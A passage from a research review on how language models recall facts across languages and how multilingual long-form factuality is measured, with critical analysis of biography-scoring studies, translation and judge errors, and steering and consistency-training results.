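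The larger group includes both missing facts and facts that the model could have recalled from an English prompt. Before the answer appears, the word for the relation, "religion" in the Thai example, normally becomes the top-ranked word. At layer 16, it ranked first for 43% of the English prompts and 33% of the others. Adding five solved examples in the prompt's language brought the rate close to the English level, so without them the model often seems not to have identified which relation the prompt was about.

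To repair the conversion step, Lu and colleagues averaged the model's internal state over many translation prompts, subtracted the average over factual prompts and added the resulting vector at layer 21. When the model had internally reached the correct answer in English, its final answer was then right 68% of the time, up from 40%. A second vector, based on solved examples, strengthened the earlier recall step. Together, the two vectors raised accuracy by 19 points on average and by almost 38 in the weakest language. The vectors are averages over many questions, so they can't contain the answer to each new one. The gains are therefore good evidence that the weights already held many of the facts that the model had failed to give.

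These results don't show how many facts the model lacked. The model was also poor at translation, succeeding only 56% of the time when asked just to translate the answer word. Some conversion failures may therefore come from weak translation rather than from failing to use an ability it has. All six languages also have a lot of training text.

Other experiments also locate a language-dependent step late in recall. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) used patching, which copies internal states from one run of a model into another, in 10 languages. The representations of subject and relation worked across languages, but the step that extracts the answer depended on the language. *Can you map it to English?* (2026) reports that patching in the middle-layer state from the English version of an item can correct a wrong prediction in another language. That result is less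 informative about stored facts, because the tasks tested language understanding and the copied state may already contain the answer.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that, in all eight languages shown, the model was more likely to recall facts that appeared often in the training text. It recalled Russian facts that appeared more than 1,000 times almost perfectly. A rare fact may leave only a weak trace, which an English prompt can bring out but a Bengali prompt often can't. In that case, missing knowledge and unstable answers would differ only in degree.

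### Training for consistency

If the knowledge is already there, a little training should make it available in more languages, including on facts that the training doesn't cover. von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, built 58,807 multiple-choice questions in 12 languages from Wikidata. They trained two models with about 7 billion parameters each: OLMo-2, which learned mostly from English, and Qwen-2.5, which is more multilingual. They compared four methods:

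- Supervised fine-tuning shows the model the right answer in each language separately.
- DCO, from *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, brings the model's probabilities for the answers into line across languages.
- CM-Align uses the model's behaviour in English as the standard for the other languages.
- Their version of GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model answer in all 12 languages. It earns 1 point per correct answer, loses half a point for an answer outside the options and gets an extra point if all 12 are right.

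To test recall without answer options, they used KLAR, a set of short factual questions in 17 languages, 10 of which the training had not included. They removed items that overlapped with the training facts. The table gives the starting values in percent and the changes in points:

| | Right in all 12 languages | Free answers, trained languages | Free answers, new languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OLMo-2, before** | 1.7 | 24.6 | 13.3 |
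| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.1 | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| DCO | +4.7 | +6.3 | +4.0 |
| CM-Align | +2.6 | +11.8 | +8.9 |
| GRPO | +0.2 | +8.4 | +5.9 |
| **Qwen-2.5, before** | 5.3 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +3.4 | +2.8 | +4.1 |
| DCO | +6.5 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| CM-Align | +1.6 | +5.6 | +3.2 |
| GRPO | +2.4 | +9.4 | +8.2 |

The training can't have taught the models the test facts, so gains in free answers must come from better use of knowledge they already had. Part of the gain may come from the form of the answers, since the scorer compares strings and allows at most ten tokens. In one case, the base model had "London" internally but failed to produce the Spanish "Londres". Practice at answering in the right language would fix such errors, which a reader might not have counted as factual errors. But supervised fine-tuning on the same questions helped much less, so familiarity with the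 questions probably doesn't explain most of the gains.

DCO made Qwen more consistent when it chose from a list, but not when it answered freely. Consistent choices from a list are therefore poor evidence that a model can produce the fact unaided. Von Rad and colleagues gave OLMo more general training on parallel translations of talks. Its multiple-choice accuracy barely changed, but its free-answer score fell by 7.5 points in the trained languages. The steady multiple-choice accuracy suggests that OLMo had not forgotten the facts, which a test of free answers alone would not have shown. Qwen's scores fell on both kinds of test, so lost knowledge is harder to rule out.

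The paper concludes that inconsistency has less to do with missing knowledge than with unreliable access. Its results support this for the facts that training recovered, but those are a minority. GRPO raised OLMo's accuracy from 8% to 17% in Japanese and from 63% to about 74% in English, so the gap between the two languages grew slightly. The remaining Japanese errors could come from missing facts or from facts that this training failed to reach. The models are also small, and larger ones may behave differently.

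### When several answers are right

As with the rival inventors of radio, two different answers can both be right. The chess champion Boris Spassky held Soviet and later French citizenship, and a model may favour one in English and the other in Spanish. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, studied such preferences by asking four open models each question ten times at each of two temperatures, settings that control how much the answers vary. He then compared the distributions of answers with the Jensen–Shannon distance:

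$$D(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Here *P* and *Q* are the shares of each answer in the two languages. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the languages have no answer in common. For Sen's birth year, the distance from English is 0.30 for the unstable Bengali pattern and 0.46 for the shifted one.

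Manev found average differences ranging from 0.13 between Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 between Bulgarian and Korean. Questions about capitals averaged 0.13 and questions about occupations 0.41. Some of the difference is sampling noise. Two batches of ten answers drawn from the same 60/40 split would differ by about 0.15 on average, and a question with many acceptable answers produces more noise than one about a capital.

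He then tried to make Gemma 3 12B, asked in English, answer as it did in Bulgarian, German or Spanish. Persona prompting told the model to take the perspective of a typical person who was born and lives in the country. Steering added a vector to the internal state, computed from pairs of English-preferred and target-preferred answers. A third method trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, on the same pairs. The table gives the distance to the target language's answers for the version of the pairs that produced the most reliable effects:

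| Target | Before | Persona | Steering | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.583 | 0.490 | 0.504 | 0.501 |
| German | 0.524 | 0.396 | 0.436 | 0.458 |
| Spanish | 0.466 | 0.411 | 0.436 | 0.462 |

The changes were statistically significant with all three methods for Bulgarian and German, but with none for Spanish. A persona prompt doesn't contain the answer, so its success means that an English question can draw out answers the model normally gives in Bulgarian. Manev therefore calls the inconsistency at least partly a problem of which answer the model selects. Still, most of the distance remained, and the measure reflects closeness to the Bulgarian answers whether or not they are correct. Naming a country may also prompt the model to guess what people there would say. In a separate test of customs such as dinner times, the persona raised the share of locally typical choices from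 33% to 86%, while steering and the adapter had almost no effect.

Steering also changed answers that needed no correction. In one setting, the Spanish vector moved answers away from the target distribution for 234 ordinary subjects and towards it for 58. The vector therefore does more than switch between two stored answers, so its success on the selected questions is weaker evidence of a hidden preference than the persona result is.

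### What unstable recall does to a long text

A biography usually states each fact once, so the model gets one attempt at each. Bengali biographies in the data of Vu and colleagues average 46 claims. If a model always got 26 of those claims right and got each of the other 20 right 60% of the time, an average of 26 + 12 = 38 claims would be true, a precision of 83%. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation would be about 2.2 claims, so two versions of the same biography could easily differ by 5 points in precision.

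Scoring more people reduces this noise, but the average stays near 83%, even though the model's most frequent answer to each question would be right every time. Unstable recall therefore lowers true precision *p*, and a single score isn't enough to distinguish it from missing knowledge. Different defaults don't necessarily lower *p*. A biography that calls Spassky a Soviet citizen and one that calls him French can both be accurate, even if the reference page supports only one of them.

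The errors in a real text probably aren't independent. A model that has written 1924 as Sen's birth year may use it to work out her age at later events, so that one error produces several false claims.

Nobody seems to have tested these effects on long texts in several languages. The experiments with repeated sampling, training and steering all used short answers or multiple-choice questions. A first test would be to generate the same Bengali biography ten times and compare the versions.

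## Long-form factuality scores measured in many languages

Two studies from 2024 ran a decompose-then-verify pipeline on biographies in many languages, and a third had native speakers judge the claims in three languages. All three found large differences in score between languages. These differences only loosely follow the amount of training text a language has, and they vary considerably with the model tested, the reference source and the people in the sample. The models date from 2023 and 2024.

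### National leaders in nine languages

Shafayat and colleagues requested biographies of about 80 people who led their countries in 2015, from Barack Obama and Xi Jinping to Hery Rajaonarimampianina of Madagascar, in nine languages: English, German, French, Spanish, Arabic, Swahili, Chinese, Korean and Bengali. They picked the year at random from the years before large language models, so that the web would contain at least some text about each leader. GPT-3.5 translated the biographies into English. Mistral-7B, a small open model, then split them into claims and judged each claim against the leader's English Wikipedia page. Shafayat and colleagues combined these judgments with a second, statistical check.

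These are GPT-4's scores, overall and by the leader's continent, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Language | Mean | Standard deviation | America | Africa | Europe | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.633 | 0.087 | 0.641 | 0.624 | 0.640 | 0.627 |
| German | 0.627 | 0.094 | 0.642 | 0.622 | 0.628 | 0.616 |
| Swahili | 0.619 | 0.096 | 0.637 | 0.643 | 0.610 | 0.585 |
| English | 0.615 | 0.086 | 0.632 | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.613 |
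| French | 0.613 | 0.110 | 0.655 | 0.595 | 0.594 | 0.609 |
| Bengali | 0.582 | 0.149 | 0.574 | 0.579 | 0.589 | 0.585 |
| Arabic | 0.515 | 0.167 | 0.559 | 0.493 | 0.522 | 0.485 |
| Korean | 0.487 | 0.208 | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.476 | 0.490 |
| Chinese | 0.487 | 0.230 | 0.502 | 0.453 | 0.514 | 0.479 |

Spanish, German and Swahili all score slightly above English, so these scores don't support the paper's conclusion that English is the most accurate. If the standard deviations describe the spread between individual biographies, each of the top five means has a standard error of about one point, so those five languages are effectively tied.

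Ranking languages by their training text doesn't work either. Chinese has vastly more text than Swahili and scores 13 points lower. Script fits the results better. The five languages at the top use the Latin alphabet and the four at the bottom don't. The same split appears in the scores that Shafayat and colleagues give for other models, five of which are shown here:

| Language | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.0 Pro | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
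|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| French | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Spanish | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| German | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Swahili | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Chinese | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Korean | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Arabic | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Bengali | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

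In all eight models in the study, no language in a non-Latin script scored higher than a language in Latin script, although Bengali tied with English and French for GPT-4o. Aggarwal et al. and Goldman et al. found a similar advantage for Latin script on short questions. A model may fail to recognize a name in another script, or the translation back into English may garble it. The scores can't separate these explanations, but the study's own test of the translation step found average errors of only a few points.

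One pipeline scored every model, so the Bengali row helps show whether a gap comes from the scorer or from the model's texts. GPT-3.5 scores 45 points higher in English than in Bengali, Claude 3 Opus scores 34 points higher, and GPT-4o scores the same in both. If the scorer rejected enough true Bengali claims to create a 45-point gap, GPT-4o should also have scored lower in Bengali. Most of GPT-3.5's gap therefore probably comes from the texts it wrote, which may contain wrong facts, refusals or garbled output.

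The standard deviations for Chinese and Korean suggest that a minority of complete failures may be lowering the mean scores. Scores for English biographies have a standard deviation of about 9 points, compared with 23 for Chinese ones. If a quarter of the Chinese biographies scored 0.10 and the rest scored like the English ones, the mean would be 0.49 and the standard deviation 0.24, close to the published figures. The model might have mistaken the person in those cases, even though native speakers found almost all the transliterated names in a sample correct. Slightly weaker recall of every leader would also lower the mean, but it wouldn't spread the scores so widely. The individual scores would show whether complete failures explain the lower means.

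Even the English score of 0.615 looks low for GPT-4 writing about heads of state. On a set of ChatGPT's English biographies, the pipeline's average score of 64.0% was close to the human annotators' 62.6%, but errors that cancel out can produce such a match. With an *s* of 0.80 and an *f* of 0.37, for example, a text with a true precision of 62.6% would get about 64%, and one with a true precision of 95% would get only 78%. A scorer that is right on average for ChatGPT could therefore score a more accurate model much too low.

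The differences between continents are less convincing than those between languages. Shafayat and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is more accurate about America and Europe, and scores are highest for American leaders in six of the nine languages. But the averages across languages are 59% for America, 58% for Europe, and 57% each for Africa and Asia. The largest difference between continents within one language is 7 points, in Arabic, and with 20 leaders per continent, its standard error is about 5 points. The scores for America also include the leaders of Australia and New Zealand. Longer English Wikipedia pages about some leaders could also raise their scores, because the pages would support more of the claims.

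### Famous people in 19 languages

Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, used a larger sample: 485 people who have a Wikipedia page in all 19 of the languages they chose. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages:

- Very high: English, with 46% of the archive.
- High: Japanese, French, Spanish, Chinese and Polish, with roughly 2% to 5% each.
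- Medium: Vietnamese, Turkish, Persian, Korean, Arabic, Hungarian, Thai and Hindi, with 0.2% to 1% each.
- Low: Bengali, Malay, Tamil, Swahili and Javanese, with 0.1% or less each.

The study tested a small and a large model from each of three open families, LLaMA-3, Qwen2 and Aya-23. For every person and language, each model received three wordings of the request, such as "Tell me a biography of" and "Give me a biography of". Each wording appeared once in English, with a phrase such as "in French" added, and once in the target language. That makes about 330,000 requests. Mistral-7B again extracted and judged the claims, this time without the second statistical check.

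There were three set-ups. In the first, the request was in English, GPT-4 translated the answer into English, and the judge checked it against English Wikipedia. The second differed only in the language of the request. The third took the same texts as the second but left them untranslated and checked them against Wikipedia in their own language. The results, averaged over all six models, were:

| Languages | English request, English Wikipedia (%) | Own-language request, English Wikipedia (%) | Own-language request, own Wikipedia (%) | Claims per text in the three set-ups |
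|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (English) | 73.7 | 71.8 | 70.3 | 79 / 82 / 103 |
| High | 70.2 | 69.3 | 58.5 | 68 / 73 / 65 |
| Medium | 64.7 | 61.3 | 47.8 | 54 / 59 / 49 |
| Low | 56.9 | 47.6 | 44.4 | 38 / 34 / 53 |

For the medium group, making the request in the target language instead of English lowers the score by 3.4 points. Checking the same texts against local rather than English Wikipedia lowers it by another 13.5. The gap between English and the medium group is 22.5 points in the third set-up, compared with 9.0 in the first.

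The English row works as a control because the request is in English and the source is English Wikipedia in every set-up. The score still moves by 3.4 points, from 73.7% to 70.3%. Something incidental must be responsible, perhaps the words "in English" at the end of the request or a needless pass through the translator. Making the request in the group's own language lowers the medium group's score by no more than this, so it's weak evidence that the language of the request matters there. The same step lowers the low group's score by 9.3 points, which is stronger evidence.

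The 13.5-point difference is clearly more than incidental, but it has several causes. Local Wikipedia often contains less information. The judge also has to work in another language in the third set-up, while it reads only English in the other two. Chataigner and colleagues noticed that Mistral often translated the claims into English while extracting them, without being told to, so it would then have compared English claims with, say, Thai passages. The subject model's knowledge can't explain any of the difference, since the texts are the same.

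### One set of texts with and without a gap

The averages hide how much LLaMA-3 70B's scores depended on which Wikipedia the judge used. With own-language requests and English Wikipedia, the model scored 66.7% in English, 68.6% in the high group, 68.1% in the medium group and 67.4% in the low group. When the judge checked the same texts against local Wikipedia, the scores were 67.1%, 56.0%, 51.5% and 49.8%. A study of this model alone could have reported either roughly equal accuracy across the groups or a 17-point deficit in the low group relative to English.

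LLaMA-3 70B is an exception, as the low-resource scores of the six models show:

| Model | English request, English Wikipedia (%) | Own-language request, English Wikipedia (%) | Own-language request, own Wikipedia (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 70B | 67.3 | 67.4 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 67.5 | 57.4 | 48.7 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 46.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 43.3 | 37.8 | 42.2 |
| Aya-23 8B | 32.9 | 28.4 | 41.7 |
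| Aya-23 35B | 52.2 | 28.3 | 38.0 |

Switching to local Wikipedia lowers the scores of the three better models by 8 to 18 points and raises those of the other three by 4 to 13. The average drop for the low group is only 3.2 points, mostly because these changes cancel out. Thin reference pages alone would lower every score, so they can't explain the increases.

A less discriminating judge would explain both. If it accepts fewer true claims and more false ones, the factor *s* − *f*, which scales the true differences between models, shrinks and their scores converge. In the low-resource group, the six models span 39 points against English Wikipedia and 12 against local Wikipedia. The span falls from about 20 points to 10 in the medium group and stays near 11 in the high group. If *s* and *f* are the same for every model's texts, the local pipeline distinguishes true from false claims about 30%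 as well as the English one in low-resource languages. That assumption is rough, but the local pipeline clearly discriminates less well in these languages, so the low-resource scores from the third set-up are weak evidence of which model is more accurate.

The Aya models are also at a disadvantage because neither officially supports any of the five low-resource languages. The scores include the length penalty for texts with fewer than ten claims. The formula printed in the paper differs from the one in Min's code and would cut the score of a nine-claim text by 63% instead of 11%. It is probably a misprint, but if the software used it, short texts in low-resource languages would have lost much more than intended.

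The three wordings of each request also give a rough idea of how stable long texts are. In the second set-up, the standard deviation of the score across biographies of the same person was 5.1 points in English and 10.2 in the low group. Chataigner and colleagues read this as less consistent output in low-resource languages, but much of the difference follows from length. If each claim were independently correct with a probability equal to its group's average score, the standard deviation would be 5.0 points for English texts, with 82 claims, and 8.6 for texts in the low group, with 34. Real claims aren't independent, and versions of one biography share many of them, so this is only a benchmark. But it suggests that the doubled standard deviation is poor evidence of unstable recall.

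### How many correct claims a text contains

Multiplying the score by the average number of claims gives an estimate of the supported claims per text, a stand-in for the correct ones:

| Languages | English request, English Wikipedia | Own-language request, English Wikipedia | Own-language request, own Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (English) | 58 | 59 | 72 |
| High | 48 | 51 | 38 |
| Medium | 35 | 36 | 23 |
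| Low | 22 | 16 | 24 |

In the second set-up, the low-resource group's score is about two thirds of the English score, but its texts contain about a quarter as many supported claims (16 against 59). This is mostly because the models write less in those languages. Even LLaMA-3 70B, which shows no gap in precision in this set-up, produces about 32 supported claims per low-resource text and 61 per English one.

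These figures are approximations because the average of a product isn't the product of the averages. For a text with *n* claims and score *S*,

$$\mathbb{E}(nS)=\mathbb{E}(n)\,\mathbb{E}(S)+\mathrm{Cov}(n,S)$$

and the estimate leaves out the covariance. Take one text with 20 claims and a score of 90%, and another with 80 claims and a score of 60%. The estimate is 50 × 0.75 = 37.5 supported claims per text, while the true average is (18 + 48)/2 = 33. If longer texts are usually less accurate, the table is therefore a little too generous.

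The claim counts also differ between the second and third set-ups, even though both used the same texts. The pipeline extracted 82 claims per English text in one and 103 in the other, and the count for the low group went from 34 to 53. Either the translation drops content or extraction from the original text produces extra claims, such as duplicates. It is reasonable to compare counts within one column, but the rise from 16 to 24 supported claims in the bottom row doesn't mean that the texts contain more information than the second set-up indicated.

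Shafayat and colleagues saw the same pattern. Their Bengali texts scored only 3 points below the English ones but contained fewer correct facts because they were much shorter. Swahili's high score might reflect short texts with vague claims, though nobody seems to have checked how specific the claims are.

### Refusals, irrelevant texts and the wrong language

A text has to exist and be about the right person before its score means anything. Vu and colleagues had native speakers sort 100 texts per model and language and then judge the claims of the relevant ones against the person's Wikipedia page in that language. The last column is again score times claim count:

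| Model and language | Relevant | Irrelevant | Declined | Claims per text | Score (%) | Supported claims per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Spanish | 72 | 1 | 27 | 81.4 | 82.9 | 67 |
| GPT-4, Arabic | 63 | 8 | 29 | 61.8 | 74.3 | 46 |
| GPT-4, Bengali | 68 | 29 | 3 | 46.4 | 72.0 | 33 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0, Spanish | 62 | 27 | 11 | 79.4 | 67.2 | 53 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0, Arabic | 61 | 37 | 2 | 70.9 | 59.3 | 42 |
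| Gemini Pro 1.0, Bengali | 60 | 40 | 0 | 58.9 | 58.8 | 35 |

GPT-4's failures were mostly refusals in Spanish and irrelevant texts in Bengali. A pipeline without native speakers would have left out the refusals and scored the irrelevant texts. If those texts contained no supported claims, GPT-4's score would fall from 72% to 50% in Bengali and from 83% to 82% in Spanish. The gap between the two languages would grow from 11 points to 31, even though the relevant biographies would be the same.

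Models can also rank differently on precision and on the number of supported claims. In Bengali, GPT-4's precision is 13 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini's longer texts contain slightly more supported claims. Which model is better depends on whether the reader minds missing facts or wrong ones more. Counting all requests, including failures, GPT-4 delivered about 49 supported claims per requested biography in Spanish, 29 in Arabic and 23 in Bengali.

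The two larger studies couldn't sort texts this carefully. Chataigner and colleagues rejected texts in the wrong language and texts with fewer than 20 distinct words. This filter catches endless repetition but not a fluent biography of the wrong person. Between 71% and 95% of the texts passed, depending on the model and the request language. For Qwen2 72B, 74% passed after English requests and 89% after requests in the target language, so comparing the two set-ups partly means comparing different sets of texts.

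The LLaMA models mostly answered in English when the request was in another language, and only 22% of their texts passed the language filter at first. After Chataigner and colleagues named the desired language in the translated request (e.g. "in French"), 88% passed. The LLaMA models also often wrote Japanese in Latin letters, which the filter rejected. The filter recognized few texts from any model as Malay or Javanese. Some of the rejected texts may have been in Malay, because software easily confuses it with the closely related Indonesian. Either way, the low-resource averages depend heavily on Bengali, Tamil and Swahili.

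Discarding these texts makes sense for measuring what a model knows, but it leaves out the main problem for a user who asks in Javanese and gets an answer in another language.

### The choice of people

Each study's sample favours a different kind of famous person. The 485 people in Chataigner and colleagues' study all have pages in 19 Wikipedias, including the Javanese one, which has 73,000 articles. People with that many pages are famous worldwide, and Chataigner and colleagues found that their sample was heavily skewed towards American citizens and English speakers. There must be plenty of English training text about such people, so the gaps in that study may be larger than they would be for the people Tamil or Swahili speakers ask about.

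Shafayat and colleagues include one leader per country, which spreads the sample geographically but leaves few people in each region. For example, they report that Chinese texts contained the most correct facts about Eastern Asia, but their list has only three leaders from that region, those of China, Japan and South Korea. In Swahili, GPT-4 scored highest on African leaders, and 3.6 points higher on them than in English, but with 20 leaders that could be chance. Continents are also a poor stand-in for languages, since the African group includes Egypt and Algeria as well as Kenya and Angola.

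Vu and colleagues selected people by region and by five levels of rarity, based on page views. Only their sample, of the three, deliberately includes obscure people, which probably helps explain why so many requests led to refusals or irrelevant texts. Because they selected people separately for each language, the difference between Spanish and Bengali may partly reflect which people were selected.

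English Wikipedia can have less detail about local figures than Wikipedia in the local language. In *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) selected 300 women whose French, Chinese or Azerbaijani page is longer than their English one. The French pages averaged 102 claims, while the English pages about the same women averaged 30. If a model reproduced such a French page without error, a scorer that relied on the English page would support at most about 30% of its claims. Song and colleagues chose these women because their local pages are richer, so the ratio isn't typical of Wikipedia. But it shows how much the choice of people can lower a score when the reference stays in English, as it does in the set-ups that treat all languages alike.

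### Results for newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated these biography studies with models from 2025 or 2026, and the old gaps are a poor guide to current ones. In Shafayat and colleagues' scores, English led Bengali by 45 points for GPT-3.5, 4 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0 for GPT-4o, all released within about a year of each other. English still led by 34 to 44 points for Claude 3, from early 2024, so the gap didn't narrow at every company at the same time.

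Newer work covers parts of the problem. *MAD-Fact* (2025) introduces a long-form benchmark for Chinese, since most existing ones are in English. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025), which studies how models use a text supplied with the question, adapts FActScore to Spanish and Danish by adding the Wikipedias in those languages as reference sources. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) uses a trained detector to estimate error rates for long answers in 30 languages. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) tests whether models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 can spot false statements in several languages, but does not measure the accuracy of what they write.

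The closest result for newer models is in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, by Thoresen and Smart (2026). They trained classifiers to mark the words in an answer that depart from the text supplied with the question, and used them to check answers from five models, including Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B, in English, Danish, German and Icelandic. Error rates were higher in languages with less training text, and highest in Icelandic. For the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, up to 60% of answers contained at least one error.

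This test measures how faithfully a model uses a text it is given, so a high rate in Icelandic doesn't mean that the model knows fewer facts in Icelandic. The classifiers were also trained on artificial errors in each language, and a less accurate Icelandic classifier could mark sound answers as faulty. None of the five models is close to the strongest systems of 2026, and the test has not been applied to those systems' long texts in languages other than English.

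## The same facts scored in different languages

Researchers can isolate a scorer's errors by giving it the same statements in several languages. True precision *p* is then the same in each language, so any difference in the measured score must come from the scoring pipeline or the translation of the statements.

### English biographies in translation

Shafayat and colleagues took English biographies written by ChatGPT, whose claims annotators had already checked for the original *FActScore* study. They used GPT-4 to translate the biographies into the other eight languages, then ran the translations through the usual pipeline, including GPT-3.5's translation back into English and the second, statistical check.

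The error is the human score minus the pipeline's score, so a positive error means that the pipeline scores the text too low. The last two columns compare each language's scoring error with the gap in GPT-4's biographies of national leaders:

| Language | Correlation with human scores | Mean error | Shortfall relative to English (points) | GPT-4's measured gap to English (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
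| English | 0.84 | −0.014 | | |
| German | 0.83 | −0.007 | 0.7 | −1.2 |
| French | 0.80 | −0.004 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Spanish | 0.81 | −0.014 | 0.0 | −1.8 |
| Swahili | 0.81 | −0.015 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.82 | 0.021 | 3.5 | 10.0 |
| Chinese | 0.81 | 0.040 | 5.4 | 12.8 |
| Korean | 0.80 | 0.009 | 2.3 | 12.8 |
| Bengali | 0.84 | 0.027 | 4.1 | 3.3 |

The pipeline scores the English texts 1.4 points too high and the Chinese ones 4.0 points too low, a difference of 5.4 points for the same facts. If such errors carry over unchanged to GPT-4's biographies, they explain about two fifths of the 12.8-point gap between English and Chinese, less than a fifth of the Korean gap and all of the Bengali one. The four languages that the pipeline scores more than a point too low all use non-Latin scripts, so scoring error probably accounts for some of the advantage that Latin-script languages have in the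 biography scores.

These estimates are rough. The error for a single biography has a standard deviation of 13 or 14 points. With the 44 texts that Shafayat and colleagues report for the English comparison, each mean error has a standard error of about 2 points. Differences between languages should be somewhat more certain because the underlying texts are the same. In a second run, the Chinese error was 2.9 points instead of 4.0.

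The error may also not carry over unchanged, because it depends on how many of the claims are true. Let Δ*s* and Δ*f* be the amounts by which the pipeline's acceptance rates for true and false claims are lower in Chinese than in English. The shortfall is then

$$m_{\text{English}}-m_{\text{Chinese}}=\Delta s\,p+\Delta f\,(1-p)$$

In the test, *p* was about 0.63. If the shortfall of 5.4 points comes entirely from rejecting more true claims, Δ*s* is about 0.086. The shortfall would then grow to about 8 points, or nearly two thirds of the measured gap, for biographies of heads of state with a true precision of 0.95. If the shortfall comes entirely from rejecting more false claims, it would shrink to less than 1 point for the same biographies. Distinguishing between these cases would require verdicts on individual claims, not just average errors.

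The correlations are less informative than the errors, because subtracting 20 points from every Chinese biography's score would not change the correlation with the human scores. But values of 0.80 to 0.84 suggest that the pipeline ranks biographies within each language about as well as it ranks the English ones.

Changing the translator affects some languages much more than others. With Google Translate instead of GPT-3.5, the error rose from 2.9 to 8.8 points in Chinese and from −1.2 to 5.8 in Spanish, but hardly changed in French. Using Google Translate would therefore have lowered the measured accuracy of the same Spanish biographies by about 7 points.

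By contrast, without the statistical check, Mistral with retrieved passages scored the texts 15 to 18 points too high in all eight languages. An error this uniform distorts the level of the scores far more than the gaps between languages. Chataigner and colleagues used Mistral without the check, so their scores against English Wikipedia may well be too high in every language.

Text translated from English is probably easier to score than text composed in another language. GPT-4's Chinese translations of English answers are likely to keep the English order of ideas and use standard equivalents for names and titles, which GPT-3.5 can easily translate back into English. A biography originally written in Chinese may contain local job titles, idioms, unusual spellings of foreign names, or details that English Wikipedia omits. Fluent translations also lack the garbled or irrelevant passages that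 models sometimes produce in weaker languages. However, the test texts are translated twice and an ordinary Chinese biography only once, so any mistake GPT-4 makes when translating into Chinese counts as a scoring error. On balance, the test probably understates the scoring error for original text.

### Judges that read each language directly

The pipeline translates everything first, so its judge reads only English. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested five judges on untranslated parallel material in 25 languages. It covered five tasks: answering questions about a passage, school mathematics, translation, summarization and dialogue. The instructions were in English, and the judges saw only the dataset's reference answers, so a perfect judge would have accepted all of them.

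The question-answering task, XQuAD, is the closest to scoring an atomic claim. The judge reads a passage, a question and a short answer taken from the passage, and decides whether the answer is correct. The mathematics task requires the judge to work out a solution, and the other three require it to assess quality as well as facts.

Fu and Liu measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

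$$\kappa=\frac{P-P_e}{1-P_e},\qquad P_e=a^2+(1-a)^2$$

Here *P* is how often the verdicts in two languages match, on average over all pairs of languages, and *P*ₑ is how often they would match by chance if the judge accepts a share *a* of the answers. Solving for *P* gives the last column for XQuAD, which covers 11 languages:

| Judge | Correct answers accepted (%) | Kappa | Implied agreement between two languages (%) |
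|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97.7 | 0.14 | 96 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 96.9 | 0.30 | 96 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.5 | 0.36 | 92 |
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 0.37 | 91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.0 | 0.07 | 69 |

Fu and Liu conclude from kappas of about 0.3 or less that models are not yet reliable judges of multilingual output. But GPT-3.5's kappa is only 0.14 even though its verdicts match between languages 96% of the time, because it accepts almost everything and chance agreement is therefore about 95%. For passages and short answers, only Llama's verdicts often differ between languages. The judges did worse on mathematics, where GPT-4o accepted 85% of the correct answers and Aya only 56%.

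Agreement with English also varied by language. On XQuAD, the kappas for Spanish and German ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. On the mathematics task, Llama's kappa for Telugu was 0.002, so its Telugu verdicts matched its English ones about as often as expected by chance.

Low agreement doesn't necessarily produce a gap in scores. If a judge wrongly rejects 10% of the English answers and a different 10% of the Hindi answers, kappa falls slightly below zero but the two scores are equal. A gap appears only if the acceptance rate differs between languages, and the figures above don't show whether it does because they are averages over languages. All the answers were correct, so the results measure only *s*, and a judge that accepted everything would get a perfect score.

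Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades on a five-point scale raised its kappa on XQuAD from 0.25 to 0.32. Fu and Liu also recommend a majority vote of three open models, which reached 0.32 on the yes-or-no version of that task. The vote scored well above the worst of the three but below Qwen alone, so it mainly helps someone who doesn't know which judge is best.

Few studies check their judge in every language they use. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 computational linguistics papers that used a model as a multilingual or low-resource judge. Of these, 23 compared the judge's output with human judgments or reference labels in at least one language, two tested only its internal consistency, and eight reported no check. Three of those eight used the judge on texts in low-resource languages such as Nepali and Yoruba.

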